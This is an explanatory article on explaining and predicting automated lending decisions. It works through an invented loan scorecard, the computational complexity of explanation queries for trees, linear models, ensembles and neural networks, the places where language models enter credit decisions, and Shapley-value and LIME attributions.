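# Explainability and Predictability in Automated Decisions: Tractable Statistical Models and Generative AI

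## How an automated decision is made, and where a language model can enter it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer program makes, or largely prepares, from data about that person. Banks use such programs to grant or refuse loans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and public offices to check claims for benefits. For decades the program was usually a small statistical model, such as a scorecard, which adds points for each answer and compares the total with a threshold; a regression, which gives each fact a weight and sums the results; or a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions. Models like these are tractable, meaning they are small or regular enough that anyone can compute their output, and answer predefined questions about it exactly, with modest effort.

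A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that produces its answer one word-piece, or token, at a time. Unlike a scorecard, it can process a letter, a bank statement or a policy manual, and it can return a verdict with reasons in fluent prose. How far anyone can explain or predict the result depends heavily on what the LLM is used for. Using one to copy figures from payslips is very different from using one to choose borrowers, though both bring AI into lending. To tell such cases apart, one needs to look at the whole decision loop, which is the path from a person's data to a score, a decision, a notice of reasons and the outcomes that people use to revise the model.

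### An invented loan scorecard

The scorecard below is invented and small enough to check by hand. A lender asks five yes-or-no questions and approves anyone who scores at least 6 of the 11 points. Real scorecards usually have more questions and more detailed answers, but they work the same way.

| Question | Points for "yes" | Applicant's answer | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years in the same job? | 3 | Yes | 3 |
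| No missed payment in the past year? | 4 | No | 0 |
| Debts below 35% of income? | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| One month's savings? | 1 | No | 0 |
| Owns home? | 1 | No | 0 |
| Total | 11 | | 5 |

The applicant has a steady job and modest debts, but missed a payment during the year, has almost no savings and rents their home. The application scores 5 points, so the lender refuses the loan.

Points of this kind typically come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The lender collects past loans, notes the five answers for each borrower and whether the borrower repaid, and finds the weights that fit those outcomes best. The method works in log-odds. The odds of repayment are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of not repaying, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For the invented lender the fitted line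 is:

log-odds of repayment = −1.5 + 0.6 × points

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). At 5 points the log-odds are 1.5, the odds about 4.5 to 1 and the probability 82%. At 6 points the log-odds are 2.1, the odds about 8.2 to 1 and the probability 89%. Each further point multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The points are the regression's weights divided by 0.6, so a steady job, worth 3 points, adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the log-odds, and a clean payment record, worth 4, adds 2.4. A real regression's weights would not convert to whole points, so the lender would round them.

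Banks have long used this method. In an opinion summarised by the consultancy iason, the European Central Bank (ECB) noted that linear and logistic regression are transparent and well established in banks' risk management.

### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with data from the application form, the lender's own records and a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories. Somebody then turns this data into features, the fixed set of facts that the model accepts. In the example, the features are five yes/no answers, and even these require judgement. Before any arithmetic begins, the lender must decide whether a payment that arrived three days late counts as missed, and whether a promotion within one company restarts the count towards two years in the same job. For the applicant above, the decision about the late payment is worth 4 points.

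The score is calculated from the regression, but the lender chooses the threshold. Whether it makes sense to refuse an applicant with an 82% chance of repayment depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose a repaid loan earns £100. At this applicant's odds of 4.5 to 1, lending loses money on average if a default costs more than about £450. At odds of 8.2 to 1, lending makes money on average if a default costs less than about £820. A lender whose typical loss lies between those figures will set the threshold at 6 points. A lender with a typical loss below about £450 would have approved the same applicant.

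Policy rules come next. They apply whatever the score, so an applicant with all 11 points can still fail one. *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*, by Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, describes this stage more fully. Quirini works at the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, and the other two work at Experian, a credit bureau that also sells decision software. Their system combines a score for the risk of default, an affordability check, yes/no rules about the applicant's past dealings with the bank and record at the credit bureau, and an estimate of the loan's expected profit. The affordability check uses ratios such as debt to income and, for mortgages, loan to property value. The system then approves the application, rejects it, or refers it to a person.

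The referred cases go to human review, which varies widely in what it involves. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them between May and August 2025. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), models mostly supported human decisions on credit, though banks sometimes fully automated decisions on small retail loans. The banks also meant different things by a "human in the loop". At some, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

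A refused applicant may then receive a notice of reasons. For the invented applicant, the lender can list the three questions on which the applicant scored no points, or name only the missed payment because it lost the most points. Both notices would be true, but they would lead the applicant to do different things.

The last step is feedback, in which the lender waits to see which borrowers repay and refits the model on the new outcomes. This record is incomplete because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Between revisions the model normally stays fixed. None of the 13 banks let a model go on learning after deployment, which *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the need to keep models stable and auditable. With a scorecard, two people who give the same five answers therefore get the same score until somebody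 changes the card.

### How a language model turns a prompt into a decision

Suppose the lender uses an LLM instead of the scorecard to assess the application. An employee or a program writes a prompt containing the lender's instructions, perhaps its lending policy, and the applicant's details, followed by a request to approve or refuse the application. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, it updates the numbers for each token using those for other tokens, so "missed" affects how the network processes "payment", and both affect how it processes later tokens. These updates depend on billions of weights, which the developer fixed during training.

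The network's last step scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results over all tokens. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A decision is a token or a short run of tokens, such as "refuse", which another program has to find in the output and act on.

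This last step resembles the scorecard's calculation. If we consider only the tokens "approve" and "refuse", with scores *a* and *r*, the probability of "approve" is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *r*))), which is the logistic regression formula with *a* − *r* as the log-odds. The scorecard's log-odds are a constant plus at most five known amounts, whereas the LLM uses billions of weights to compute them from every token of the prompt, so they can depend on the order of the sentences and on the applicant's name if the file contains it.

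The scorecard's 82% is an estimate, based on past loans, of the probability that a borrower will repay, whereas the LLM's figure is the probability that a certain word comes next. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, then adjust it towards answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Neither stage requires loan repayment records. The LLM's figure may still track credit risk, because the training text includes much of what people have written about credit, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

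Many current LLMs write a long series of intermediate steps before giving a decision. These steps become part of the text from which the network computes the decision, so sampling a different token early on can lead to a different decision. If the prompt asks for reasons after the decision, the LLM generates them in the same way, token by token, with the decision already in the text. Some vendors sell a variant called a typed classifier, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and writes no text.

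### Five places in the loop

Making the decision is only one of the jobs an LLM can do, and the other four leave more of the old machinery standing.

An LLM can extract features from documents. The applicant uploads payslips and bank statements, and the LLM returns the five yes/no answers, which the scorecard adds up as before. The arithmetic can still be fully inspected, but the score is only as reliable as the answers. If the LLM overlooks the missed payment, the applicant has 9 points and gets the loan. If it misreads the job's start date, the total falls to 2 and the estimated chance of repayment to 43%.

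A language model can help write the decision rule in advance. An analyst asks it to propose questions or points for a scorecard, or program code, then tests the result on past loans and fixes the final rule. The model is not used when an applicant is assessed, so the decision is as tractable as the rule itself, whether a person or a language model proposed it.

The language model can make the decision itself, as just described. The network then handles every step from the file to the decision, and the lender has no separate score to consult unless it also computes one.

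A language model can explain a decision that another model has made. Quirini and colleagues propose this for the system described above. Their LLM receives the result and the figures behind it, retrieves passages from the bank's policies and the relevant law, checks whether the decision conforms to them, and writes a justification. In their illustration, instalments would take 33% of the applicant's income and the bank would expect to lose €640 on the loan, so the justification cites the policy section that the request fails to meet. When the system finds no adequate source, it is supposed to abstain and pass the case to a person. The LLM does not change the scoring logic but can flag a decision for revision, so in practice its role includes some review. The paper sets out a design and gives no figures on how often the checks or explanations are right. This matters because two of its authors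 are from the company whose platform the design uses.

Finally, a language model can advise an official. A loan officer, benefits caseworker or judge receives a summary or recommendation and then decides. The official formally makes the decision, but how much of it is theirs in practice depends on how often they depart from the advice and whether they also look at the file.

One process can combine several of these. A lender might use one LLM to extract the features, a scorecard to decide whether to lend, and a second LLM to write the letter. The
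statement "The bank uses AI for lending" would describe this process, but it would also describe one in which an LLM decides who gets a loan.

### Use in lending in 2026

Official surveys suggest that LLMs are now common in finance but that few firms let them decide a customer's case. The most recent large survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, and published in October. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems they reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The nearest equivalent in the 2024 survey, use cases built on large general-purpose models, was 17%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The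 increase is too large to be due to sampling chance, but its exact size is uncertain because both the mix of firms and the questions changed after 2024, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) pointed out.

These figures are counts of systems, so a coding assistant counts as much as a credit model. The survey's questions about AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with limited human direction) are more relevant to who makes the decisions. Among the 105 firms that answered them, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to approve outcomes for customers or planned to within a year.

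In the euro area, the evidence on credit is more direct, though older. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring. They gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons, and relied on established methods, mainly models built from decision trees. Singh and colleagues warned against generalising from such a small sample. Still, ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, and those ten were about two thirds of all the large banks that reported having it in production as of mid-2025.

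Since then, banks have adopted generative AI mainly for other work. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, named IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line uses such as customer support. Machado said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision used some kind of AI. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reported that nearly nine in ten used generative AI, but the two figures are so close that they may come from the same count. In a survey by the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2025), 55% of banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, most commonly to detect and report suspicious activity and to assist customers.

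## What makes a decision model tractable

The invented scorecard is tractable in two senses. It is small enough to work by hand, and a program can answer questions about its behaviour exactly and in a reasonable time. One such question is what the applicant would have to change to get the loan.

A model is often tractable in one sense but not the other. Nobody could read through a decision tree with a million endpoints, but a laptop can almost instantly find the smallest change that reverses one of its decisions. Two lists of a hundred weights fit on a couple of pages, yet if a lender uses both lists together and the weights are long numbers, no known method quickly answers even simple questions about the result in every case.

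A computer can easily analyze any type of model that has very few inputs. A neural network with five yes/no inputs has only 32 possible input combinations, so a program can run them all and look up any answer in the resulting list. With 30 inputs the list has about a billion entries, and with 60 inputs it has more than a billion billion. Tractability therefore depends on how fast the work grows as the model grows, which is the subject of computational complexity theory.

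### Four questions about one refusal

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this growth to compare kinds of model. It considers models that turn yes/no facts into a yes/no decision, and defines four questions, or queries, about a single case.

The minimum change is the smallest number of answers that must change to reverse the decision. The applicant has 5 points and needs 6, so the minimum change is one answer. Saving a month's income, owning a home or having a clean payment record would each be enough. The query doesn't account for effort, so saving a month's income and buying a house count equally. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) uses a more general definition that gives each change a weight, which somebody who knows the field has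 to choose.

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. The missed payment alone is not one, because an applicant who missed a payment but gave the best possible answer to every other question would score 7 and be approved. If the applicant also has no savings, the best possible total is 6, which is still an approval. If the applicant also rents, it is 5, and the lender refuses. The smallest sufficient reason for this refusal is therefore the three "no" answers together, and the applicant's steady job and modest debts play no part in it. Barceló and colleagues treat checking a proposed reason and finding the smallest one as separate queries, because one can be much harder than the other.

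The remaining query, counting completions, fixes some of the answers and counts the ways of answering the rest that lead to approval. For an applicant with a missed payment, there are 16 ways to answer the other four questions, which are worth 3, 2, 1 and 1 points. The applicant can reach 6 only by losing at most one of those points. That leaves three ways: "yes" to everything, to everything except savings, or to everything except owning a home. For someone with a clean payment record, 13 of the 16 ways lead to approval. These shares are probabilities only if the other answers are independent and "yes" is as likely as "no", which is rarely true of real applicants.

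### Why sorting is enough for a scorecard

Trying every combination would answer all four queries on this card, but a lender with 50 questions needs a better method. A simple way to find the minimum change is to list the points the applicant would gain by changing each answer, sort them from largest to smallest, and add them up from the top until they cover the shortfall. Here the gains are 4 for the payment record, 1 for savings and 1 for a home, while changing either of the other two answers would lose points. No other set of the same size can gain more than the answers at the top of the list, so if the top two don't cover the shortfall, no pair will.

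The same list gives the smallest sufficient reason for refusal. Fixing the applicant's answers one at a time, starting from the top, lowers the highest total still possible from 11 to 7, then 6, then 5. Once that total is below the threshold, the fixed answers guarantee refusal. No smaller set of answers could guarantee it, because each step removes as many points as possible.

Sorting works because each fact's weight does not depend on the other facts. A clean payment record adds 4 points whether the applicant is a homeowner or a tenant. Any linear model, which adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold, has this property, but trees and neural networks generally do not.

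### How hard the queries are in general

In complexity theory, P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly. For example, if someone claims that two particular changes would reverse a decision, a program can check by rerunning the case with those changes. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such evidence. For example, a single applicant who shares the listed facts but gets the opposite decision proves that the list is not a sufficient reason. Proving that the list is sufficient may require ruling out every such applicant.

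The second level of the hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, combines both difficulties. An example is deciding whether some set of three facts is a sufficient reason, because even when the right three are given, confirming that they suffice is still a coNP problem. The class #P covers counting the solutions to a problem rather than deciding whether one exists.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, whether or not they belong to it. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no fast method solves an NP-hard problem on every input. The hardness results below rely on this assumption or similar ones.

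Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams, linear models and plain feed-forward neural networks. A decision diagram is a chart of yes/no questions in which separate paths may merge but no path repeats a question. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose paths never merge. Linear models include the scorecard. The neural networks pass numbers through layers of weighted sums and replace negative results with zero.

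| Query | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete, even for trees | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These results partly support the common belief that simple models are easy to explain. No query is easier for networks than for the other two families, and most are harder. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees. The table does not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer classification, however, Barceló and colleagues found that, under standard assumptions,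 the minimum change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6.

### Why one tree can be hard to explain

The invented scorecard can be rewritten as a tree with ten endpoints. The tree first splits applicants by whether they have missed a payment. An applicant who has missed one needs a steady job, modest debts, and either savings or a home to get the loan. An applicant who has missed none gets the loan with either a steady job or modest debts. If they have neither, they need both savings and a home.

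Three of the queries take a single pass over the endpoints. To find the minimum change, a program compares the applicant's answers with the path to each approving endpoint and keeps the path with the fewest differences. To check a sufficient reason, it confirms that every approving endpoint conflicts with at least one of the fixed answers. To count completions, it adds up the cases that each approving endpoint covers. Applicants with a missed payment have two approving endpoints. One comes before the question about owning a home, so it covers two cases. The other covers one, so the total is again three.

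The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. The applicant's path through the tree lists all five answers, although three are enough to guarantee refusal. A program can shorten the list by removing one fact at a time and restoring it if the remaining facts no longer guarantee the decision. This is fast, but the result depends on the order in which facts are removed. For example, an applicant who answers "yes" to everything scores 11. If the program removes the payment record and then the home, it ends with the steady job, modest debts and savings, worth exactly 6 points. None of these three can be removed, but the payment record and steady job alone would have guaranteed approval with 7 points.

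Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, showed that a single case can have exponentially many of these irreducible reasons. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, even for a decision tree. Any irreducible reason is still true and may be all that an applicant needs. A lender that promises the shortest one has to solve a much harder problem than finding any irreducible reason.

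Decisions made by separate "if" rules can be harder to explain than those made by a tree, even though the rules look simpler. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies rule sets that give a case one decision if any rule applies and the opposite decision otherwise. Even finding an irreducible reason is hard for these rule sets, although it is in P for a single tree. A tree sends every applicant to exactly one endpoint, whereas rules can overlap, and deciding whether they jointly cover everyone is already difficult. The difficulty depends on the number of rules, and the paper gives efficient methods for sets with only a few.

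### Why whole-number points help

Counting completions is #P-complete for linear models in general, but the scorecard's small whole numbers avoid the problem. A program can record how many ways lead to each total instead of listing all 16 ways of answering the four open questions. After the question about the job, there is one way to have 0 points and one way to have 3. After debts, there is one way each to have 0, 2, 3 and 5. After savings and home ownership, the numbers of ways to reach totals from 0 to 7 are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Totals of 6 and 7 lead to approval, so there are 2 + 1 = 3 approvals.

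The method saves work by merging sets of answers that have the same total. For a card with 50 questions and a maximum of 1,000 points, it needs about 50,000 additions instead of checking roughly a million billion combinations. If the lender had kept its regression weights to ten decimal places, few totals would match and the record could double in length with each question. Rounding the weights to points therefore makes exact counting easy, as well as making the card easy to use by hand. Barceló and colleagues showed that even when a linear model has long weights, a program can efficiently estimate the count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no method can do this for every neural network.

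Questions about the whole model can also be harder to answer than questions about one applicant. Suppose the lender wants to know whether it could drop the question about owning a home without changing anybody's decision. On the invented card it could not, because the applicant with 5 points would have been approved as a homeowner. In general, the lender must check whether any combination of answers falls just short of the threshold. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of questions that settles every case is coNP-complete for linear models but in P for trees, the reverse of the pattern for finding the smallest reason for one applicant's decision.

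Tractability also depends on the values each fact can take. *Generalized additive models* extend the scorecard by replacing fixed points with a curve for each fact, so the contribution of income, for example, can rise and then level off. According to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), most kinds of explanation for these models are far easier to compute if each fact can take only a limited set of values than if it can take any number. Scorecards that sort income or age into a few bands fall into the easier group.

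### What happens when models vote

Many lenders combine several models into an ensemble, which decides by a majority or weighted vote of their predictions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) shows that voting removes most of the advantages of simple models. For ensembles of trees and of linear models alike, finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete, checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and counting becomes #P-complete. These tasks fall in the same complexity classes for neural networks.

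Finding the minimum change and checking a sufficient reason are already hard with two linear models. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. For example, a lender might require approval from two scorecards with the same weights, one approving totals at or above a target and the other approving totals at or below it. An applicant then succeeds only if their total equals the target, so finding any successful application means solving the subset-sum problem. The proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard uses five linear models.

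These proofs depend on weights with many digits. For two scorecards with small whole-number points, a program can extend the counting method above to pairs of totals, and the queries stay manageable. The number of possible combinations of totals grows quickly with the number of scorecards, and Bassan and colleagues proved that counting for large ensembles is hard even when all the weights are small whole numbers.

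Trees behave differently because choosing one endpoint from each tree settles the vote, so a program can work through the combinations of endpoints. Three trees with 20 endpoints each have 8,000 combinations, while a hundred such trees have 20¹⁰⁰, a number with 131 digits. Every query except the smallest sufficient reason therefore stays tractable for a fixed, small number of trees, but an ensemble of many trees is hard even if each tree is tiny. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. The euro-area banks described earlier, which score credit mainly with models built from trees, cannot assume their models are tractable just because a single tree is.

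Finding a change that is only close to the minimum is also difficult. Artelt and colleagues studied a measure that adds the size of a change to the remaining gap between the model's output and the desired one. They proved that no fast method can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large multiple of the best for networks with a single hidden layer, ensembles that average the outputs of trees, or models that base each output on the most similar past cases. Their proofs apply to yes/no inputs, and much less is known about continuous ones.

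### Reasons that hold in most cases

A strict sufficient reason can be long, because it must hold for every possible combination of the other facts. One remedy is to require that it hold in only, say, 80% of them. On the scorecard, the missed payment alone leads to refusal in 13 of 16 cases, or 81%, so it qualifies.

The relaxed version produces shorter reasons but is harder to compute. Unlike a strict sufficient reason, a relaxed one can stop being sufficient when another true fact is added. Adding the applicant's steady job to the missed payment, for example, lowers the share of refusals from 81% to 63% (5 in 8). Dropping facts one at a time therefore may not find an irreducible reason, and finding one is NP-hard even for a single tree. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that approximation is also hard. Under a slightly stronger assumption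 than usual, no fast method can distinguish trees where a few facts nearly guarantee the decision from trees where even a weak guarantee requires almost all the facts.

Explanations are easier to compute when they cover a model's decisions on average over many people. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that if the guarantee is an average over a fixed set of data, a program can quickly find an irreducible set of facts for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network. A lender could use this to report which facts generally settle its decisions on past applications. The report would not tell a particular refused applicant which facts settled their case, and finding those facts remains hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

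Another refinement leaves out unrealistic cases. The count of 3 in 16 gives every combination of answers equal weight, including any that rarely occur. To exclude these, the lender needs a second model that recognises realistic applicants. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved that the difficulty of explaining the decision then depends mainly on this second model. If it is a neural network, finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete even when the decision model is a scorecard. A lender that chose a scorecard for its tractability can therefore lose that advantage by making its explanations more realistic.

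### What follows for large language models

Most of these theorems concern networks far simpler than an LLM, so applying them to LLMs takes an inference. Bassan and colleagues state their results for every type of network at least as expressive as a plain feed-forward one. Transformers, the networks behind most LLMs, contain feed-forward layers, so a fast method that worked for all transformers would very probably work for the simpler networks too. The theorems rule that out if P and NP differ. This inference applies to transformers in general and does not show that a particular LLM is hard to analyse on a narrow task.

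Some results apply directly to idealised transformers. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analysed a version in which each position in the text draws on exactly one other position at a time. They asked whether such a model accepts any text and whether two models accept exactly the same texts. In lending, this means asking whether any application could succeed and whether an updated model would decide every application as the old one did. Both questions are complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input, which is far beyond the classes in the table. For idealised transformers with both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that almost all such questions are undecidable, so no algorithm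 can answer them correctly in every case.

These proofs allow texts of any length, whereas a real LLM accepts only a limited number of tokens, so in principle someone could test every possible input. In practice there are too many to test, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens.

Free text is also a problem because the four queries assume a fixed list of facts. An applicant's letter has no such list, so someone must first decide what counts as changing one fact. A lender can avoid this by giving the LLM a fixed template with five yes/no blanks. If the LLM always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 32 runs produce a complete table of its decisions, and every query about the template has an exact answer. But the LLM is then equivalent to a lookup table, and the lender no longer benefits from its ability to read the letter.

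As the number of blanks grows, some queries remain more practical than others. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that for any model that runs quickly, a program can try every small change to see whether one reverses the decision. A form with 100 yes/no facts has 100 single changes and 4,950 pairs, so about 5,000 runs would be enough to find a reversal that needs one or two changes, or to rule one out.

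Sufficient reasons have no such shortcut, because proving one means ruling out every exception. Suppose the lender fixes some facts, fills in the rest at random and gets 1,000 refusals in 1,000 runs. It can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations lead to approval. But if 30 facts remain open, there could still be around three million exceptions. A lender using an LLM this way may be able to tell an applicant exactly which small change would have reversed the refusal, but have no proof that the facts listed in its letter guaranteed that refusal.

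### Worst cases and human readers

The hardness results all concern worst cases. They show that no fast method works for every model of a given kind, but a particular lender's model may be much easier. Some programs translate an ensemble of trees into a logical formula and search for an exact answer, and they may succeed quickly, though this isn't guaranteed. Artelt and colleagues observe that methods without guarantees often find useful changes, and suggest asking for a reasonably good explanation when the best one is too hard to find. They also argue that if an application requires exact explanations, the choice of model has to take this into account.

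Most definitions of interpretability depend on what people can understand, so Barceló and colleagues do not present computational complexity as the definitive measure of it. For example, a decision tree with a million endpoints has fast, exact methods for three of the four queries, but it would be too large for any loan officer to read.

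## Explaining a statistical model's decision, and measuring the explanation

A lender can explain a refusal under the invented scorecard by showing the applicant the card. The points are the whole model, so anyone who reads them can see exactly how they produced the total. A lender that uses a neural network or several hundred decision trees has nothing comparable to show, so it usually runs a second method after the decision to describe what the model did.

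Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, call a model interpretable if people can follow its internal workings and derive its output by hand. They call it explainable if some method gives people partial information about it, such as which facts matter most, without any guarantee about the model's structure. Many authors use the two words interchangeably.

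### What makes a model readable

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), readability has three parts, and a model can have some without the others.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The scorecard needs at most five additions. A tree can be too large to read as a whole and still be quick to use. With a balanced tree that has a million endpoints, a person has to answer only about 20 questions for each applicant.

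Decomposability means that each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. A scorecard built on anonymous or heavily processed features would fail this test even if it were short. Lipton also warns against reading too much into weights that look intuitive. The link between vaccination and flu risk, for example, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. On the scorecard, the single point for owning a home reflects how ownership relates to repayment once the model includes the other four answers. If the lender removed the savings question and refitted the card, owning a home could be worth two points instead of one.

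Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. For linear models, training provably reaches a single best solution. No similar guarantee exists for modern neural networks, although their training works well in practice.

Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor trees are interpretable by nature. A regression with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

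### Dividing a score among the facts

The usual way to explain an opaque model is feature attribution, which credits an amount to each input. The most common version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts about the applicant. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the facts in the set S are known. With n facts in all, the Shapley value of fact i is:

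φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that excludes fact i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected output when fact i is revealed and the facts in S are already known. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected output from revealing fact i when the facts are revealed in random order.

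Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that only this division has three properties. First, a base value plus the amounts assigned to the facts equals the model's output. Second, a missing fact is assigned zero. Third, if the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, the amount assigned to it does not fall.

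For a scorecard the formula becomes very simple. If the answers are independent of one another, learning fact i changes the expected score by its weight times the difference between the applicant's answer and the average answer, whatever else is already known. Every term in the sum has the same second bracket, and the first brackets add up to 1, so:

φᵢ = weight × (value − average value)

Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants have no missed payment. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, so this applicant's missed payment is worth 4 × (0 − 0.8) = −3.2 points. It is not −4, because the average score already allows for the 20% of applicants who missed one. With invented averages for the other questions, the full division is:

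| Question | Points | Applicant | Share answering "yes" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years in the same job? | 3 | 1 | 60% | +1.2 |
| No missed payment? | 4 | 0 | 80% | −3.2 |
| Debts below 35% of income? | 2 | 1 | 50% | +1.0 |
| One month's savings? | 1 | 0 | 50% | −0.5 |
| Owns home? | 1 | 0 | 40% | −0.4 |

The average applicant scores 6.9. The five amounts add up to −1.9, which gives the applicant's 5 points.

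These figures depend on who else applies. If only half of all applicants had clean records, the same missed payment would count for −2, even with the same card and the same applicant. The figures also measure distance from the average score, but the applicant's outcome depends on the threshold of 6. A month's savings has an attribution of only −0.5, yet saving that much would reverse the refusal, as would a clean payment record.

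### How SHAP and LIME handle an opaque model

Other models usually have no such shortcut. An exact calculation needs the expected output for every subset of the facts, and the number of subsets doubles with each added fact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general.

Lundberg and Lee's software, SHAP, estimates the values instead. Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, picks some subsets of the facts. For each subset, it keeps the applicant's own values for those facts, fills in the rest from other people's records, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. It then fits a linear regression to predict each average from the facts that were kept. The regression gives the most weight to the smallest and largest subsets. With five facts, a subset of one or four gets a weight of 1/5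 and a subset of two or three gets 1/15. If all subsets are included, these weights make each fact's coefficient exactly its Shapley value.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also fits a simple model to the opaque one. LIME generates variations on the case, runs the opaque model on them, and fits a linear model with few terms to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the case. The linear model describes how the opaque model behaves near that one case.

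The user chooses how near the cases LIME considers must be to the original, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose a program applies LIME to the scorecard's decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and counts only the applicant and the five cases that differ by one answer. Changing the payment record, savings or home ownership alone turns the refusal into an approval, so all three get the same coefficient. If the program instead gives all 32 possible cases equal weight, the payment record gets a coefficient of 0.625, five times the 0.125 for savings. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and do not guarantee that the amounts add up to the model's output. Because LIME samples its variations at random, a second run can also give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and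 other sources of uncertainty.

### Where attributions mislead

Correlated facts cause the most trouble, because "the expected output when only some facts are known" then has two meanings. The interventional version draws the missing facts from the whole population, as if they were unrelated to the known ones. The conditional version draws them from people who share the known facts.

Suppose the lender drops the home ownership question from the card, and that half the applicants have savings and the same half own homes. For someone with neither, the interventional version assigns −0.5 to savings and nothing to home ownership. The conditional version assigns −0.25 to each. Home ownership gets a share because learning that a person rents reveals that they have no savings, even though buying a home would add no points to the score.

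*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from health survey records, leaving out body mass index. The conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit. They argue that this can help reveal, for instance, whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive fact that its builders excluded. For a refused borrower, they recommend the interventional version. In a test on loans from the US platform LendingClub, they set each applicant's facts to the average one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change this test produces.

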